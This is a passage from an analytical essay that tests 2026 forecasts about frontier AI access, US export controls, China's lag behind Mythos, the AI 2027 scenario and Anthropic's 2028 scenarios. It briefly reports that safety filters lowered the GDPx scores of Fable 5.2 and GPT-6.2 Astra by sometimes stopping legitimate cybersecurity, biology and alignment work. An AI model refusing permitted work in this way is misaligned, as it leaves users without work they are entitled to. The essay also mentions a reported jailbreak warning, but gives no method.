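| Everyone else waits months and gets only products | The public had Fable 5 on its first day and GPT-5.6 13 days after the partners | Wrong so far |

The last result is a little harsh, because Leicht counted from the end of development and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it finished GPT-5.6. But in September OpenAI also put Astra on general sale, although it had rated the model at its own "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

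Anyone who assumed that the next release would resemble Project Glasswing would, like Leicht, have predicted that US firms would get access first. Leicht went further and correctly expected the government to take over part of the decision. This was easier to foresee because, as he mentioned, officials were reportedly planning something, and Trump signed the order 20 days later.

He did not foresee that access could shrink again. In his sequence, a model only reaches more people over time, but in June the government took Fable 5 away from existing customers.

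Leicht also expected access to depend mainly on who the customer was. Developers have since found that they can sell a model to nearly everyone and block some of its uses. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that safety filters lowered the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra because they sometimes stopped work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. For a foreign software company, getting a filtered model is much better than waiting months for access, but a foreign cyber agency is hardly better off, because it wants the model for the work that the filters stop.

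Leicht's forecast may still come true. In November Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters improve, so approved users could get its next model months before the public.

Leicht also forecast that Washington would eventually use its control over access to win unrelated disputes. In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework. This is the attitude Leicht expected, but there is still no public case of American officials withholding a model to win an unrelated concession, such as a lower tariff.

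### When China would match Mythos

Forecasters could start from past lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a Chinese model would match it in early November 2026 at the average lag, in August 2026 at the shortest, and in June 2027 at the longest.

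The explicit forecasts were close to this. One came from Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes. Another was a promise that Tang Jie of Z.ai made to Elon Musk. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) words the promise slightly differently but gives the same deadline.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
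| Amodei, April, as reported by China Books Review | Chinese and open-source developers replicate Mythos | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Sentinel, April | An open-source model reaches Mythos's level | 15 December 2026 on average, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028 |
| Tang Jie, June | A Chinese model is on a par with Mythos | By the end of 2026 |
| Sentinel, later in 2026 | A Chinese model scores 160 on Epoch's index, roughly Fable's level | 73% likely by March 2027 |

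On one test, the forecasts came true early. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from further reinforcement learning and other late-stage training. One of Sentinel's forecasters had worried that a chip shortage would stop China's progress, but it didn't stop this step, which needed no new pretraining run.

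Long attacks are a harder test, and Kimi K3 did worse on AISI's simulated network attack in July than Mythos Preview had in April. Tang and Amodei look right about finding and exploiting known kinds of flaws, but there is still little evidence on carrying out a whole attack.

Amodei's estimate has also had some unfair criticism. In May he said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Moonshot released its rival model, K3, ten weeks later. But K3 rivalled American models in general ability, and the British and American testers found it well behind in the cyber capabilities Amodei was talking about.

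Estimates of a lag depend on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the follower's model with the leader's model that scored just below it, with the one that scored just above it, or with a smooth line through all the leader's models. K3 averaged 17 steps of the network attack. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 161 days earlier, averaged 16, and Mythos Preview, announced 100 days earlier, averaged 22. K3's lag is therefore more than five months by the first method and just over three by the second. A smooth line avoids choosing between the two models, but it hides the sudden break that anyone studying a jump wants to see.

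The choice of test matters as much when comparing models. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched models like Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks done without supervision. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

A Chinese developer may also choose not to release a model that matches Mythos. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) says that Moonshot deliberately limited the new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If so, a low score on cyberattack tests would be weak evidence of what Moonshot could build, and a forecaster who predicted the public release of a Chinese model equal to Mythos could be wrong even if Chinese developers were able to build one.

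Even a full match with Mythos Preview would leave China behind, because US companies have since released stronger models. In November, Deccan Chronicle reported that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max beat Fable 5.1 on coding tests, but Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a week before (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Kan and colleagues tested models on 206 very hard tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so every Chinese model they tested scored lower than that.

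Forecasts of how China would release such a model have been fairly accurate so far. In July, three of ChinaTalk's four contributors ranked a Chinese version of Glasswing as the most likely outcome, or tied for it, with odds of 45% to 65%. In their story, ministries and state companies got the model first, and ordinary Chinese firms waited months. A month later, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. An analyst quoted by Baptista and Chen similarly called this "Project Glasswing" with Chinese characteristics. However, Z.ai itself announced the delay, which was far shorter than the months in the story. Beijing may handle a later model very differently if it considers that model the real equivalent of Mythos.

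### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known attempt to write out a fast takeoff month by month. It came out a year before Mythos Preview and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent. It describes one plausible path, so a single wrong date doesn't refute it, but its main events can be compared with what has happened.

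AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI developers would start withholding some models, but it expected this to happen later than it did. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain first withholds a model in January 2027. OpenBrain says the model is too dangerous to release, but it also wants to use the model for its own research. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview nine months before that date because of the model's hacking ability, but shared it with outside companies.

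The story's treatment of allies was perceptive. In the story, OpenBrain has agreed to share models with Britain's AISI, but only those it releases to outsiders, so the British government doesn't know about the best one. In June 2026 the real AISI ended up in a similar position for a different reason. It had both of Anthropic's new models but lost them because of an American order.

In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model built by OpenBrain, a fictional company, in February 2027. That date is still two months away, and no government has publicly accused China of stealing a frontier model's weights. In the scenario, Beijing also merges China's leading AI companies into one national project in mid-2026. There is no sign that this has happened. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were still competing with each other in November, and officials spent the summer discussing controls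 with them separately.

In AI 2027, the US government takes control gradually. The Pentagon hires OpenBrain, security officials join the company after the theft, and a joint committee begins overseeing it in late 2027 after a leak to the press. In 2026 the Pentagon instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department cut off its foreign customers with a letter. AI 2027 predicted that a company the government trusted would draw it in. The scenario also assumed that one company would have a clear lead, so there was no reason to consider a competitor like Amazon reporting its partner to the White House.

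### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

A day after Leicht's essay, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a forecast meant to influence policy. It describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so China does not match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States takes no further action, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries in data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba.

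The simple formula for a chip lag can test the first scenario's numbers. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If better methods and more chips each triple a developer's effective computing power every year, the lag is

log 11 / log 9 ≈ 1.1 years

That is about 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require an 81-fold advantage. Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China had only Huawei's chips and the United States had all of Nvidia's, those figures would imply lags of about 18 and 21 months. The range is therefore possible, but its upper half requires keeping almost all American chips and methods away from China.

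Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Chip controls slow down competitors that undercut its prices, rules against distillation protect its investment in research, and promoting American AI abroad brings it customers. It gives up little by supporting these policies, because it already refuses to sell to Chinese companies. This interest is a reason not to treat the forecast as neutral, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

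ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. The complaint is fair about distillation, which Anthropic presents as one of two workarounds that keep Chinese developers close. Their gap with US developers had almost closed by January 2025, before nearly all the distillation counted so far. The complaint is less fair about chips, because Anthropic can quote Chinese executives who call the chip shortage their main constraint.

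Both scenarios assume that America's friends can rely on American models. In the first, a big lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, and the allies it gains strengthen that lead. Twenty-nine days after publication, the US government cut off every ally from Anthropic's two best models. Anthropic had not described a scenario in which the United States keeps its lead but alienates its customers.

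By December 2026, China was about three months behind on general tests, as in the second scenario, while results on the hardest tests were more like the first. Anthropic had also noted that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open source, but Moonshot later published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

Anthropic had made an earlier dated forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this advice and expresses scepticism about the forecast. The deadline is a few months away. AI has probably already met this standard in mathematics, but the case is weaker in other fields because the best model still fails many of the tasks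 set by Kan and colleagues.

### How soon capability becomes power

In late 2026, forecasters still disagreed widely about the pace of change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, and rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

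These forecasts are about different things, so all of them could be right. AI could match the best experts in 2030, hospitals and courts could take years to make good use of it, and robots could do the last human jobs in 2040. The forecasters do disagree about whether AI research itself will have to wait for slow institutions. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, and open-ended ones. If a computer can check the answers in most AI research, Patel's date is plausible. If the research depends on judgement about which problems matter, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast it will advance.

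How much a government loses by waiting for access depends on what sets the pace of change. If institutions do, a country that gets the best model a year late loses little in most of its economy, because its companies would have spent that year learning to use the previous one. The same delay could be very damaging if AI research speeds itself up. Erdil's median forecast is far off, but he gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is a high probability for something that could change the balance of power.

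Project Glasswing gives some support to both views. Firms with access to Mythos soon disclosed far more flaws, but patches for open-source software came slowly. Attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt anything, so cyber power could shift long before the economy does.

### What anyone could have foreseen about June

In the spring of 2026, a careful observer could have predicted that the US government would soon restrict some frontier model. Only a few companies made such models, all of them subject to US law, and officials had seen in Mythos Preview a capability that intelligence agencies want for themselves and fear others having. The limits on GPT-5.6 support this, since they came without a feud or a reported jailbreak. Both cases come from one administration in one month, so they are weaker evidence of how another president would act.

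The same observer could not have predicted the order of 12 June. It depended on Amazon's warning about a jailbreak, Amodei's reply to officials, Lutnick's unusual choice of legal tool and Anthropic's inability to check nationality. That inability meant the order also shut out Americans, whose complaints may have helped to end it quickly. If any of these four things had been different, the order might have come later, applied to another company or lasted for months.

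Even officials did not know the outcome in advance. According to Axios, the administration was still debating on 23 June how best to release the two models. Eight days later, the public had access to Fable 5 again.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the general forecast was so much easier. Suppose American companies release six frontier models in a year and each has a 20% chance of provoking the government. The chance that officials act against at least one is

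1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

But anyone who names a particular release in advance will be wrong four times out of five. It makes sense for a foreign ministry in this position to pay for a backup model, but not to spend time guessing which week it will need one.

### Forecasting after a jump

A jump makes past trends a worse guide just when governments most want one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's internal scores on its own version of Epoch's index. They had risen steadily until Mythos Preview, which scored about 161, roughly eight points above Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. Eight points had previously taken about six months. How fast capability will grow from there depends on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend:

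| Assumption | Points per year | Score one year after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was a one-off and the old trend resumes | 15.7 | 177 |
| The trend bent at Opus 4.5, in November 2025 | 28.8 | 190 |
| The trend bent at Opus 4.6, in February 2026 | 67.4 | 228 |

Before the jump, forecasters would all have followed the old trend and predicted roughly the growth in the first row. After it, the highest growth forecast is more than four times the lowest, and it is based on a single interval between two models. More model releases will narrow the range, but each takes months, and a government may have to decide on export controls or a shared project before that happens.

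The jump also makes the usual seven-month lag ambiguous. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so the trend alone would have reached that level in early November 2026. Chinese developers would match Mythos in June 2027 if they stay seven months behind the American trend, or in November 2026 if they stay seven months behind actual American releases. Before the jump, the two readings gave almost the same date. Groves's estimate of the Soviet bomb failed for a related reason, because he based it on little more than his belief about who held the uranium.

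Forecasts can also become false because people act on them. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so it gave defenders early access. If defenders fix enough flaws in time, a Chinese equivalent will have fewer to exploit, and forecasts of serious damage will look exaggerated even if they were right when made. Anthropic published its second scenario for 2028 hoping to prevent it. Officials in Beijing can also read the paper, and the prospect of falling two years behind gives them a reason to spend more on chips, steal weights or keep Chinese models within China.

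The people who could best forecast a capability jump work at the company about to cause it. They see the training results first, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, but they also have reasons to exaggerate those results to customers and investors and to hide them from competitors.
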